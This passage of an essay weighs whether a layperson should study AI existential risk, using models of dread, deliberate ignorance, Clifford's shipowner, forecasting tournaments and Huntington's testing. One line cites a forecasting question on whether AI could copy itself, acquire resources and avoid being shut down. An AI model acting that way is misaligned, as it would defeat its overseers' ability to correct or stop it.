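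However, fear of a diagnosis cannot deter Kőszegi's patient from precautions that don't require one, such as wearing sunscreen or a hard hat. Similarly, even if the bookkeeper is too frightened to read about AI, she still has reason to do whatever already makes sense at a credence of 0.2. For example, if it would be wise to keep a few months' pay in accessible savings, she can do that without reading about AI first.

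Kőszegi also proves that his patient will almost never avoid news that can change her expectations only slightly. A woman may be too afraid to show a doctor a lump in her breast, yet willingly show him an equally annoying inflammation that is very unlikely to be cancer. Under some further assumptions, the patient will go to the best doctor available or to none, and never to a bad one just to learn less.

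These results depend on the patient being able to adjust her treatment finely, so that even a little news improves it. The bookkeeper has only two plans. The poor inquiry described earlier could move her credence only slightly, never enough to change her plan, so it has no benefit to outweigh even slight distress. If she is information-averse, she should refuse the kind of small news that Kőszegi's patient would accept.

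### Adding dread to the example

With the better inquiry from the main example, reading first gains the bookkeeper 1.8 points, on a scale where the ordinary plan scores 100 if there is no upheaval. The inquiry has a 30% chance of raising her credence in upheaval from 0.2 to 0.47 and a 70% chance of lowering it to 0.09. Suppose that dread lowers her score by an amount that depends only on this credence, p. Let k be the number of points she would lose to dread if she were certain of upheaval.

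| Dread at credence p | Now | If alarmed | If reassured | Average after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k × p | 0.2k | 0.467k | 0.086k | 0.2k |
| k × p² | 0.04k | 0.218k | 0.007k | 0.0705k |
| k × √p | 0.447k | 0.683k | 0.293k | 0.410k |

If Kirsten's dread is proportional to her credence, reading leaves it unchanged on average, because the possible relief offsets the possible distress. She should therefore read, however large the constant of proportionality k is. Her argument for not reading needs more than the fact that bad news is depressing.

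It works if dread grows faster than credence, as it may for people who can shrug off a small chance of disaster but not a large one. Suppose dread equals k times the square of credence, so that k is the dread the bookkeeper would feel if she were certain of upheaval. Reading then raises her dread by 0.0305k on average, which outweighs the gain of 1.8 once k exceeds about 59 points. That is a lot of dread, since upheaval itself takes only 35 points from someone on the adapted plan. With k at 59, an alarm would raise her dread from about 2 points to about 13. She might lose that much if the distress lasted most of the fifteen years, but hardly if it wore off in a few months.

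For other people, dread levels off as credence rises, because the bare possibility causes most of it. A larger probability could hardly frighten the nervous airline passenger more, for example. In the table's last row, reading lowers average dread by 0.037k. With k at 59, that adds 2.2 points to the original 1.8, so the bookkeeper has a stronger reason to read than someone who feels no dread.

Not looking is easiest to defend for a person who feels nothing until her credence passes some level and then feels dreadful. Suppose the bookkeeper is untroubled up to a credence of one third and loses a fixed number of points above it. Reading gives her a 30% chance of passing that level, so she should not read if she would lose more than 6 points, a fairly ordinary amount of unhappiness. The more worried bookkeeper starts at 0.4, already above that level, and reading has a 60% chance of bringing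 her down to 0.2. If she loses 6 points to dread, reading spares her 3.6 of them on average, in addition to the 3.6 she gains from choosing better. So two people with the same temperament can have good reason to make opposite choices if one starts out calm and the other frightened.

If reading about a risk couldn't change a decision, any dread that grows faster than credence would be reason enough not to look. In the LessWrong post *To know or not to know*, arisAlexis (2025) considers whether everyone should hear about the coming changes. When a reader complained that the post left out human extinction, arisAlexis replied that knowing you may die adds no value if you can do nothing to change course.

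Yet the post itself lists things that a person with no influence over AI could do with the knowledge. She could take the life-changing trip now, declare her love, buy shares, or look after her health in the hope that AI will one day cure ageing. Some of this advice conflicts, since arisAlexis tells younger readers both that they will have no pension and that they should own part of the companies that will get rich. Even so, several of her own decisions may depend on the answer. arisAlexis weighs these benefits against the anxiety that the knowledge would cause, after allowing for the shock that an unprepared person would suffer later. On this view, people should certainly know about a change coming tomorrow, but probably not about one fifty years off.

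### Beliefs that people hold for comfort

People may also protect themselves from dread without deciding to. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) propose that people's beliefs balance comfort against good decisions. A person who thinks about the future is happier today if she overestimates the chance that it will go well. But she also acts on her beliefs, so she can't enjoy expecting to be rich while saving as though she will be poor. In their theory, she holds whatever beliefs give her the highest average well-being over her life, given that outcomes depend on the true probabilities rather than her own.

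A little optimism usually does more good than harm. Someone who has chosen exactly the right amount to save loses almost nothing by saving slightly less, because small changes near the best choice make little difference. She benefits from brighter expectations at once. The bookkeeper has only two plans, so mild optimism may not change her choice. If the evidence warrants a credence of 0.2 and hers is 0.1, she will follow the same plan and lose nothing. If it warrants 0.4 and hers is 0.3, she will choose the ordinary plan, worth 68, over the adapted plan, worth 71, and lose 3 points.

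The theory predicts that people will be more accurate when mistakes would harm them more. Brunnermeier and Parker point to weather forecasters and people who set published betting odds, who predict very accurately. They suggest that people approach most questions hopefully and examine their hopes only when a good deal is at stake.

This may explain why many people have never thought hard about AI, but it is a poor argument for deciding not to. Brunnermeier and Parker describe a subconscious process in which people don't know that their beliefs may be biased. Someone who puts down an article because it might frighten her knows why she feels calm. If she reasons well, she won't treat that calm as evidence that the risk is low.

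Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, and Christoph Engel, a legal scholar, defend deliberate ignorance, which they define in *Homo Ignorans* (2016) as the conscious choice not to seek or use information. They argue that it serves important functions and is not an anomaly. Their opening example, according to the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance*, is James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. When he had his genome sequenced in 2007, he chose not to learn whether he carried a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. In the Max Planck Society interview *Deliberate ignorance can be understood as a cultural skill*, Hertwig and Engel explain why people should sometimes even learn to do without information. With colleagues from other fields, they have found deliberate ignorance in social life, in strategic dealings, and where people try to control strong emotions.

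They make a good case that a person can decline to know something without being confused or cowardly. Whether that is wise depends on the question. Watson could decline to see one result and learn the rest. The bookkeeper would find it harder to avoid hearing about AI, which comes up at work and in the newspaper and affects several of her decisions.

### Whether ignorance can last

If the bookkeeper doesn't read, her credence stays at 0.2, and she doesn't go back to how she felt before she heard of the danger. One of Kirsten's critics told her much the same. The critic expected public concern to keep growing, so people would keep drawing Kirsten into conversations about AI whether or not she knew anything. Kirsten also already seemed to believe loosely that the risk might be very high, and the critic doubted that staying ignorant would make her any happier. Someone in that state already has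 much of the dread without the benefit of a considered view. Her dread is probably closer to the last row of the table than to the middle one.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that the bookkeeper will eventually learn from events whatever she would have learned by reading, but too late to retrain. By not reading, she then escapes the extra dread in only one case out of five, but gives up the whole gain of 1.8 points. If dread grows with the square of credence, k would now have to exceed about 295 before she should avoid the subject. This somewhat overstates the case for reading, because if the dread started later, she would live with it for fewer years. If she is likely to see the headlines in time to retrain, she loses little by waiting for them.

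Kirsten is less ignorant than her party answer suggests. She told a commenter that for now she goes by what mainstream AI experts outside her movement seem to be saying, and that they seem to be growing more concerned. She mainly prefers not to talk about it, and she refuses to form what her community calls an inside view, an opinion she could defend from her own understanding. The same commenter pointed out that a person can form a better-than-average opinion with far less work. Kirsten's complaint that the study would take a long time is a fair objection to forming an inside view, but a weak objection to the bookkeeper's few evenings of study.

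### The shipowner and the passenger

A person who is happier not knowing may still harm others, as when someone too frightened to take an HIV test infects a partner. *Anticipatory Utility*, a page of abstracts of Caplin's papers, describes a model of AIDS policy that accounts for the fear of testing. The aim is to find a scheme that would encourage testing and slow the spread of the disease.

The best-known moral objection to avoiding a question dates from 1877, when the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, told the story of a shipowner about to send an old and poorly built ship to sea, full of emigrants. The owner worried that she wasn't seaworthy, but an overhaul would have been expensive. So he reminded himself of all the voyages and storms she had survived, trusted in Providence, and let her sail. She sank, and everyone on board drowned. Clifford holds the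 owner responsible for their deaths, even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because the evidence he had gave him no right to believe it. He adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home safely.

The theory of comfortable beliefs fits this man rather well. In that theory, people keep their optimism in check because they suffer the consequences of their mistakes, but in his case the passengers suffered them. Brunnermeier and Parker mention a related 1982 model by George Akerlof and William Dickens, in which workers in a dangerous industry come to believe it is safer than it is and may then fail to invest in safety equipment. An engineer who is paid to build powerful AI systems could talk himself out of his worries in the same way, and other people would bear most of the risk.

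Clifford applied his demand to everyone, not only to people in charge of ships. "No one man's belief is in any case a private matter," he wrote, because people's beliefs add to the stock of ideas that everyone lives by. He said that a man too busy for the long study a question needs should also have no time to believe anything about it. Kirsten can almost accept this, since she tells people that she hasn't thought about AI and doesn't claim that it is safe. The bookkeeper's position is more awkward because, although she can decline to hold an opinion, she pays every month into a pension that she will need only if life goes on roughly as before.

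Still, she is much more like one of the emigrants than the owner. He could have had the ship repaired, his passengers had to rely on him, and he was taking their money. A passenger who never asked about the hull may have been imprudent, but nobody would call her guilty of the wreck. How much inquiry a person owes to others depends on how she could use the answer to help them. A bookkeeper with no influence over AI owes strangers very little, while a minister who regulates AI companies owes a great deal and can't excuse himself by saying that the subject upsets him.

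Arguably, even the bookkeeper has some influence, since she can vote, give money and talk to her neighbours. If reading led her to do something that cut the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, she would save eight lives in expectation, with eight billion people alive, which is a lot for a few evenings. But the one in a billion is invented, and no one knows the real figure. It could even be negative, if people who have read a little support bad policies. She might also do more good by spending those evenings on a cause she understands. Kirsten grants that forming her own view of AI might be very altruistic, and for most people it is better to think of this as a good deed they may choose to do than as a duty like the shipowner's.

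She owes more to anyone who depends on her plans. If she has a ten-year-old daughter, she makes decisions about schooling and savings that the girl is too young to check. Her dread is then a weaker excuse for not looking, because her ignorance may hurt the girl and comforts only the mother. If she can't face the subject, she could ask a sister or a friend to look into it and tell her only what to change.

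## The case for leaving the question to others

If the bookkeeper asks her sister to look into AI for her, the sister may be no better at judging the subject than she is. Both might do better to defer to people who know more.

The case for deferring rests on doubt about whether a layperson can learn much about the danger from her alarm or relief after reading about AI, and does not depend on dread.

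### Arguments that convince whether or not they are true

The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that when he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and thought him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so easily fooled. He read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and was convinced again, and he switched sides several more times. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit, so most of what had convinced him had to be false. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now sides with the professors of archaeology even when he can't answer the argument against them.

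Alexander points out that this is the right way to update. If false arguments sound as convincing to someone as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence for it, and he should keep the credence he started with. Alexander's escape also suggests an easy test for the bookkeeper. She can read the best case that AI will bring disaster and the best case that it won't, and notice whether each persuades her as she reads it. If both do, she should give little weight to the feeling of being persuaded.

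He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but makes an exception for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He thinks most people should be much more cautious than that, but he is glad that a few never learn the caution, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. His example is easier than AI in one respect, because the professors agree with one another about Velikovsky, so he knows whose view to fall back on. The bookkeeper's starting credence of 0.2 came from newspapers and conversation, so if she falls back on it, she is not deferring to anyone in particular.

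A survey at Harvard in March 2026 suggests how easily newcomers to the subject change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers an audience gave before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments and questions to him for about 35, and then the audience asked questions. Fifteen of the people who answered both times had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them gave a higher probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Their average estimate rose by 12 percentage points, and their confidence rose more than that of the better-informed groups. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

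These people had chosen to attend, some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and ten experts are too few to establish a trend. The newcomers may also have been right to change their views, since a good argument should have some effect on people who haven't heard it before. But Soares would presumably have given much the same talk if the danger were smaller than he thinks. A newcomer who knows these results can guess beforehand which way the talk will shift her view, and she should allow for that afterwards.

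Laypeople do respond to good evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes experiments in which an AI system used facts to answer people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. The conversations weakened the belief substantially, and the effect lasted. But the researchers already knew which side was right and had the AI argue for it, whereas the bookkeeper would have to work out for herself which side is right.

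### When everyone nearby agrees

An argument may also seem stronger because one's friends accept it. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls an earlier time when some people lived as if there would be no normal future. He thinks they held beliefs that made little physical sense, largely because of a "local social information cascade". In a cascade, people treat one another's confidence as evidence, even though much of that confidence comes from the same source.

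Suppose three friends tell the bookkeeper that they have looked into AI and are alarmed. Each judges as well as the good inquiry in the main example, so each is 3.5 times as likely to be alarmed if upheaval is coming as if it isn't. If they looked into it separately, her credence that upheaval is coming should rise from 0.2 to 0.91. If two of them are only repeating what the third told them, it should rise to 0.47. To find out which is the case, she would need to ask them how they reached their views, and they may not know. The same problem arises if all three dismiss the idea, perhaps because they listen to the same sceptical podcast.

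### Failed prophecies, and a discount of five

Predictions of doom have a long record of failure. Mowshowitz mentions the many religious people who have expected Judgment Day soon, often on a given date, and who often made poor decisions even given their beliefs. This record is weaker evidence about human extinction than it looks. Nobody would be left to record that a prediction of extinction had come true, so people looking back will find only failures, whether or not the predictions were reasonable when made. The record does count against forecasts of smaller disasters, because survivors could have recorded the ones that came true. It also suggests that people find it rather easy to believe the world is about to end.

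Some people discount such forecasts. One contributor to an effective altruism forum, urging readers not to overturn their lives because of AI, began with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 10% risk that AI destroys humanity or its prospects this century. The contributor's instinct is to divide figures like this by at least five, because long-range forecasting is extremely hard, history is full of surprises that no model includes, and specific predicted events often don't happen. That leaves at most 2%, which is about twice an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash. The contributor had earlier discounted an expert's 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war with North Korea in the same way.

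These are good reasons to distrust the 10%, but they don't justify dividing it by five, and it isn't clear that they favour a lower number. The contributor's own examples include the industrial revolution, which almost nobody predicted, and the internet, which many people thought wouldn't matter. In both cases people expected too little change. A world war might delay AI by wrecking the economy, or speed it up by starting an arms race. Ord had also said that his figure could be three times too high or too low, so he had already allowed for considerable uncertainty. And the rule can't apply to every forecast, as the contributor concedes. Applied to a 90% chance that humanity avoids catastrophe, it gives 18%. To use the rule, one must first decide which outcome is far-fetched, and people disagree about that in the case of AI.

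Someone could justify a factor of five by collecting many events to which similar forecasters had given a 10% chance and finding that one in fifty happened. Nobody has such a collection for catastrophes caused by AI. The number is based on feeling, and the contributor admits that the risk seems higher at three in the morning, after two hours of reading a forum about it, than over coffee on a nice day.

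But the bookkeeper's decision would depend almost entirely on the factor she chose, and she would be choosing it on a hunch about forecasts in general. If she cut her credence in upheaval from 0.2 to 0.04, even an alarm from the good inquiry would raise it only to about 0.13. That is below her threshold of one third, so she would have no reason to read anything.

### What it costs to trust a poor inquiry

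It makes more sense for her to doubt her own reading, and to ask how often it would alarm her if nothing were wrong. Suppose she is a much poorer judge of the arguments than the main example assumed, and would be alarmed with probability 0.5 if upheaval is coming and 0.4 if it isn't. She then has a 42% chance of being alarmed. Alarm should raise her credence that upheaval is coming only from 0.2 to 0.24, and reassurance should lower it to 0.17. She should keep to the ordinary plan in both cases, so the inquiry is worth nothing to her.

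If she wrongly believes that she is a good judge, it is worth less than nothing. After an alarm, she will set her credence in upheaval at 0.47 and switch to the adapted plan, which gains her 30 points if upheaval comes and loses her 15 if it doesn't.

| | She judges as well as she thinks | She judges poorly and doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of alarm if upheaval is coming | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Chance of alarm if it is not | 0.2 | 0.4 |
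| Credence she should have after an alarm | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Expected gain from true alarms | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Expected loss from false alarms | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Overall effect of reading | +1.8 | −1.8 |

So she loses 1.8 points in expectation by trusting a poor inquiry, the same amount she would have gained from a good one. This doesn't contradict the theorem that free information never hurts on average, because the theorem assumes she knows how reliable the information is.

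If a reader isn't sure whether she is a good judge, she should act on an alarm only if she thinks it more likely than not that she is. That is a lot to claim about a subject she has just started reading about. If she admits that she can't claim it, she will change nothing when she finishes reading, and will only have spent her time.

### Eight weeks of argument

If inquiry reliably led people towards the truth about AI, well-informed people who argued about it for long enough should end up closer together. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute investigated why they don't (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. Such a catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million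 years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read the case for worrying about AI and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds.

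| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even the small change in the concerned group's forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six members lowered their forecasts. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they were less worried because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, not counting one who corrected a typing error, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

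Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought about what happened to large mammals when a cleverer species arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

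The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. Each group also expected to learn a good deal from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though conformity could also explain it.

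After all this, the concerned group's median was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. At least one group must therefore have been badly wrong, even though its members were able and had time and help. The bookkeeper can hardly expect to pin down the chance of extinction in a few evenings. The disagreement is strong evidence that a layperson would learn little by investigating, but it is also a problem for the conclusion that she should defer, because these are the sort of people she would be deferring to.

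The result is less informative about newcomers. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and they had all already considered the question, so the arguments most likely to change their minds may have done so years earlier. Stubborn disagreement also occurs in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% described some change and 24% described none. The other 41% or so said it was complicated, often because they now better understood when each side's theory held.

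One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long theoretical arguments because they were predicting a break with the past, whereas a sceptic can just point to the past. Another accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one which fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records probably isn't an exception. The same reader suspected bias on the concerned side, since AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, while a superforecaster has much less to lose by changing a forecast. How much this should count depends partly on how well superforecasters predict AI, for which there is now a record.

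### How the forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that events had since settled. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Their biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Anyone who had divided these forecasts by five, believing that dramatic predictions rarely come true, would have been even less accurate.

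The forecasters made the opposite mistake on green technology, overestimating progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't occur. This is some reason to discount dramatic forecasts in general, but doing so would have been a poor policy for forecasts of what AI can do.

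The tournament also produced the best evidence for deference. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants. The gap was as large as that between an average performer and one who beats only 3% of the field. The median of the participants' forecasts beat a typical participant by about one standard deviation, which is also a large gap. The bookkeeper would therefore have done better to copy the median than to trust herself or pick one expert she liked. But participants' accuracy on these questions didn't correlate with their views on the long-run risks, so we can't tell from the scores whether the people who fear extinction or the people who dismiss it are the better guides.

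Since then the superforecasters have moved towards the experts. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to rate, on a ten-point scale, how important a technology AI would be by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. By the second survey the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public. But the panel remains divided. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from 2026, reports low median forecasts for technical benchmarks, yet a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems in a very hard programming test by 2030.

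In October, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored a wider range of people on their forecasts for the previous 18 months. It found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd, whose March 2025 article many readers had dismissed as hype. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, but a person who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

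The bookkeeper still has reason to doubt what the companies announce. They have products to sell, and people who always say "soon" will look good in any period of fast progress. Nor did every forecast underestimate the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025, in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Still, if the bookkeeper had trusted whoever had the best record on other subjects, she would have chosen the superforecasters, who were among the worst guides available on the speed of AI.

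### Choosing whom to trust

Deferring therefore takes some inquiry too, and there are more and more forecasters to choose from. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting contest, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth. The bookkeeper could ask one of these systems, but she wants to know what will happen if something else does, for instance what she will earn if she retrains. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Alexander's current blog, warns that AI systems have not yet been shown to answer such conditional questions well. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

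Even when she has chosen an authority, she has to read it with some care. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They drew on years of knowledge, but some of their figures must be quick guesses. According to the comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, readers found an error in how it had framed a question about the speed of AI progress, which involved predicting other people's judgement. The institute corrected its report, but someone who had copied the figure in the first week would have repeated the error.

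It also matters when someone defers. The forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* moved their AGI dates earlier again in the months after the end of 2025. Someone who adopted their view at the end of 2025 and then stopped following the question would have missed that change.

Mowshowitz draws a much stronger conclusion. He is very worried about AI, but he tells readers not to adopt his position or anyone else's, and not to rely mainly on what the people around them think. He writes that if the question will affect your major decisions or keep you up at night, you need to develop your own understanding and make your own predictions. A person with her own model of the subject knows which news ought to change her mind, and she is less easily swayed by her friends. But the participants in the eight-week study had their own models, and their answers still differed by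 more than a hundredfold. Following his advice also doesn't protect her from the mistake in the table above of overestimating her own judgment.

A middle course is to learn enough to judge whom to trust. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one group of forecasters puts the chance of upheaval at 0.6 and another puts it at 0.1. The bookkeeper would arrive at her credence of 0.2 by giving the first group 20% of her trust and the second 80%. If she raises the first group's share to about 47% or more, her credence will pass her threshold of one third. So she can leave the technical arguments alone and ask whether the more alarmed group deserves nearly half of her trust.

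She has a fair chance of answering that. Suppose she learns that AI has passed some test, and that the alarmed group had given this five times the probability that the other group had. Her trust in the alarmed group should rise from 20% to about 56%, and her credence in upheaval to 0.38, so she should adapt. To learn this, she would have to look up two old forecasts and one result, and check that the test is relevant to upheaval and that nobody chose it afterwards because it favoured one side.

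This works best for the question of how soon AI will be able to do her job, because forecasters have made many predictions about AI progress and some can now be checked. Nobody has a comparable record on extinction, and in the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to their views on extinction risk. On that question, she can do little more than divide her trust among several groups and be wary of any plan that makes sense only if one particular group is right.

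## What bad news does to the people who get it

Whether the bookkeeper reads about AI herself or adopts someone else's forecast, she may end up believing in a probability of catastrophe that frightens her. Her reason to avoid the question is stronger the worse she would feel and the longer the feeling would last. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where for more than thirty years people have been able to learn that they will develop an incurable disease.

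### Who wants to know

Huntington's disease slowly destroys a person's control over movement, thought and mood. Symptoms usually appear between thirty and fifty, and patients die about twenty years later. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. A blood test has been able to detect the gene since 1993. There is no cure, so a bad result is useful mainly for planning, as it was for the forty-year-old who was saving to travel.

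Most people at risk of Huntington's disease never take the genetic test for it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a close relative with the disease, usually a parent, and had not taken the test when they joined the study. About 7% took it over the next ten years, and only about 5% took it before they had any symptoms. Cost explains little of this, since the laboratory charges are $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with the consultations that most centres require.

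The exact rate of predictive testing for Huntington's disease is hard to establish. Centres usually divide the number of people they have tested by an estimate of the number at risk, and Tassicker, Teltscher and colleagues (2008) explain why such figures can mislead in *Problems assessing uptake of Huntington disease predictive testing and a proposed solution*. But the rate is clearly lower than for other genetic tests. Oster and colleagues cite uptake of around 60% for breast and ovarian cancer and 40% for colon cancer among people with a family history. Carriers of those genes can have extra screening or preventive surgery. For Alzheimer's disease, where carriers can do much less, only 25% of the relatives whom researchers contacted were interested in a test. People are also much more likely to say they would take a hypothetical test than to take a real one.

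Not everyone who goes untested is avoiding the answer. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) defines avoidance as preventing or delaying the acquisition of health information. That covers the woman who has put off her appointment for ten years, but not someone who has no clinic within reach. Oster and colleagues mention that only about 10% of people in Africa had ever had an HIV test, and distance and cost presumably explain part of that low rate. They explain much less of the low rate among the Huntington's families, who were seeing specialists every nine months.

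People who decline the Huntington's test often worry about the effect on their children, fear a bad result or have decided not to know, according to *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*. Those who take it want to end the uncertainty and plan their lives. *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, which covers 9,407 British tests between 1993 and 2014, lists reducing uncertainty as the most common reason, at 70.5%. So the test attracts people who are already troubled by uncertainty, and they have more to gain from an answer than someone who rarely thinks about the disease. This affects how to read the evidence on distress, because nearly all of it comes from them.

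### After a Huntington's result

*Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* reports distress scores for people tested for Huntington's or for one of two rare inherited diseases of the brain's blood vessels. They answered the same questionnaire once before the test and twice after getting the result. The median score for the 33 carriers was 0.32, then 0.24, then 0.35. For the 65 non-carriers it was 0.28, then 0.21, then 0.19.

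All of these medians are low. By the second follow-up the carriers were significantly more distressed than the non-carriers, but mostly because the non-carriers had become less distressed. The typical carrier was about as distressed as before the test. Some carriers did worse. The most distressed quarter scored at least 0.56 before the test and at least 0.68 at the end. Anyone who checked only once, soon after the result, would have concluded that bad news made no difference.

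Before clinics introduced predictive testing for Huntington's disease, doctors worried that people would react much worse than they did. For *A worldwide assessment of the frequency of suicide, suicide attempts*, Almqvist, Bloch and colleagues (1999) sent questionnaires to testing centres around the world. Of 4,527 people who had taken a test, 44, or 0.97%, had afterwards killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered hospital for psychiatric reasons. Five had killed themselves, and all five already had signs of the disease, as did 19 of the other 39.

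The illness itself makes suicide more likely (van Duijn, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021, *Incidence of completed suicide and suicide attempts in a global prospective study*), so the test can't be responsible for all 44 cases. Bad news probably contributed to some of them. Of the 13 people without symptoms who had a crisis within a year of the test, 11 had received a bad result, compared with the half or so expected by chance. The risk was higher for people who were unemployed or had had a psychiatric illness in the previous five years.

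### Planning as if nothing were wrong

People who avoid the test for Huntington's disease mostly avoid planning for a bad result as well. At each visit in the study that Oster and colleagues used, an examiner looked for signs of the disease and rated how likely the participant was to have it, but did not share the rating. Participants also estimated their own chance of carrying the gene. Those with few symptoms put it at about 40% on average, when it was about 50%. As the true chance approached 100%, the average estimate rose only to a little over 50%. Among people with unmistakable signs, 11% said they had no chance of carrying the gene.

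Oster and colleagues then compared the choices people made. Participants who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't. They were also more likely to divorce, make a major change in their finances and change how they spent their free time. They were more likely to start a pregnancy too, perhaps because they wanted children sooner, but the numbers are very small. People who didn't know their status behaved almost exactly like those who knew they didn't have the gene. This was true even of people whose symptoms implied a more than 90% chance of having it, apart from some sign of earlier retirement.

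Carrying on as before can be sensible when the risk is 0.5. For example, someone who should retire early only if her risk is above 0.6 should not change her plans at 0.5. But it is hard to see how so many people could have good reason to plan for a long and healthy life at 0.9. In the bookkeeper's example, keeping to the ordinary plan is 7.5 points worse than adapting at a credence of 0.5, and 25.5 points worse at 0.9.

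Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with Brunnermeier and Parker's theory that people hold hopeful beliefs for comfort. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* responds that the disease can impair people's awareness of their own condition, so it may be partly responsible. But the participants were also too hopeful when their symptoms were still mild and unlikely to have affected their judgment much.

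Participants were most likely to take the test after their symptoms had got worse, so many got their result when they had the least time left to use it. The bookkeeper could make the same mistake by not asking whether AI threatens her job until her employer starts dismissing people.

### Learning a probability: the REVEAL trial

A trial that gives some volunteers their test results and withholds them from others can show how people would have felt without a result, which a comparison of carriers with non-carriers can't. The REVEAL study did this for Alzheimer's disease by testing volunteers for ε4, a variant of the APOE gene that makes the disease more likely but not certain. Participants therefore learned a probability, which is also the most that the bookkeeper can learn about AI.

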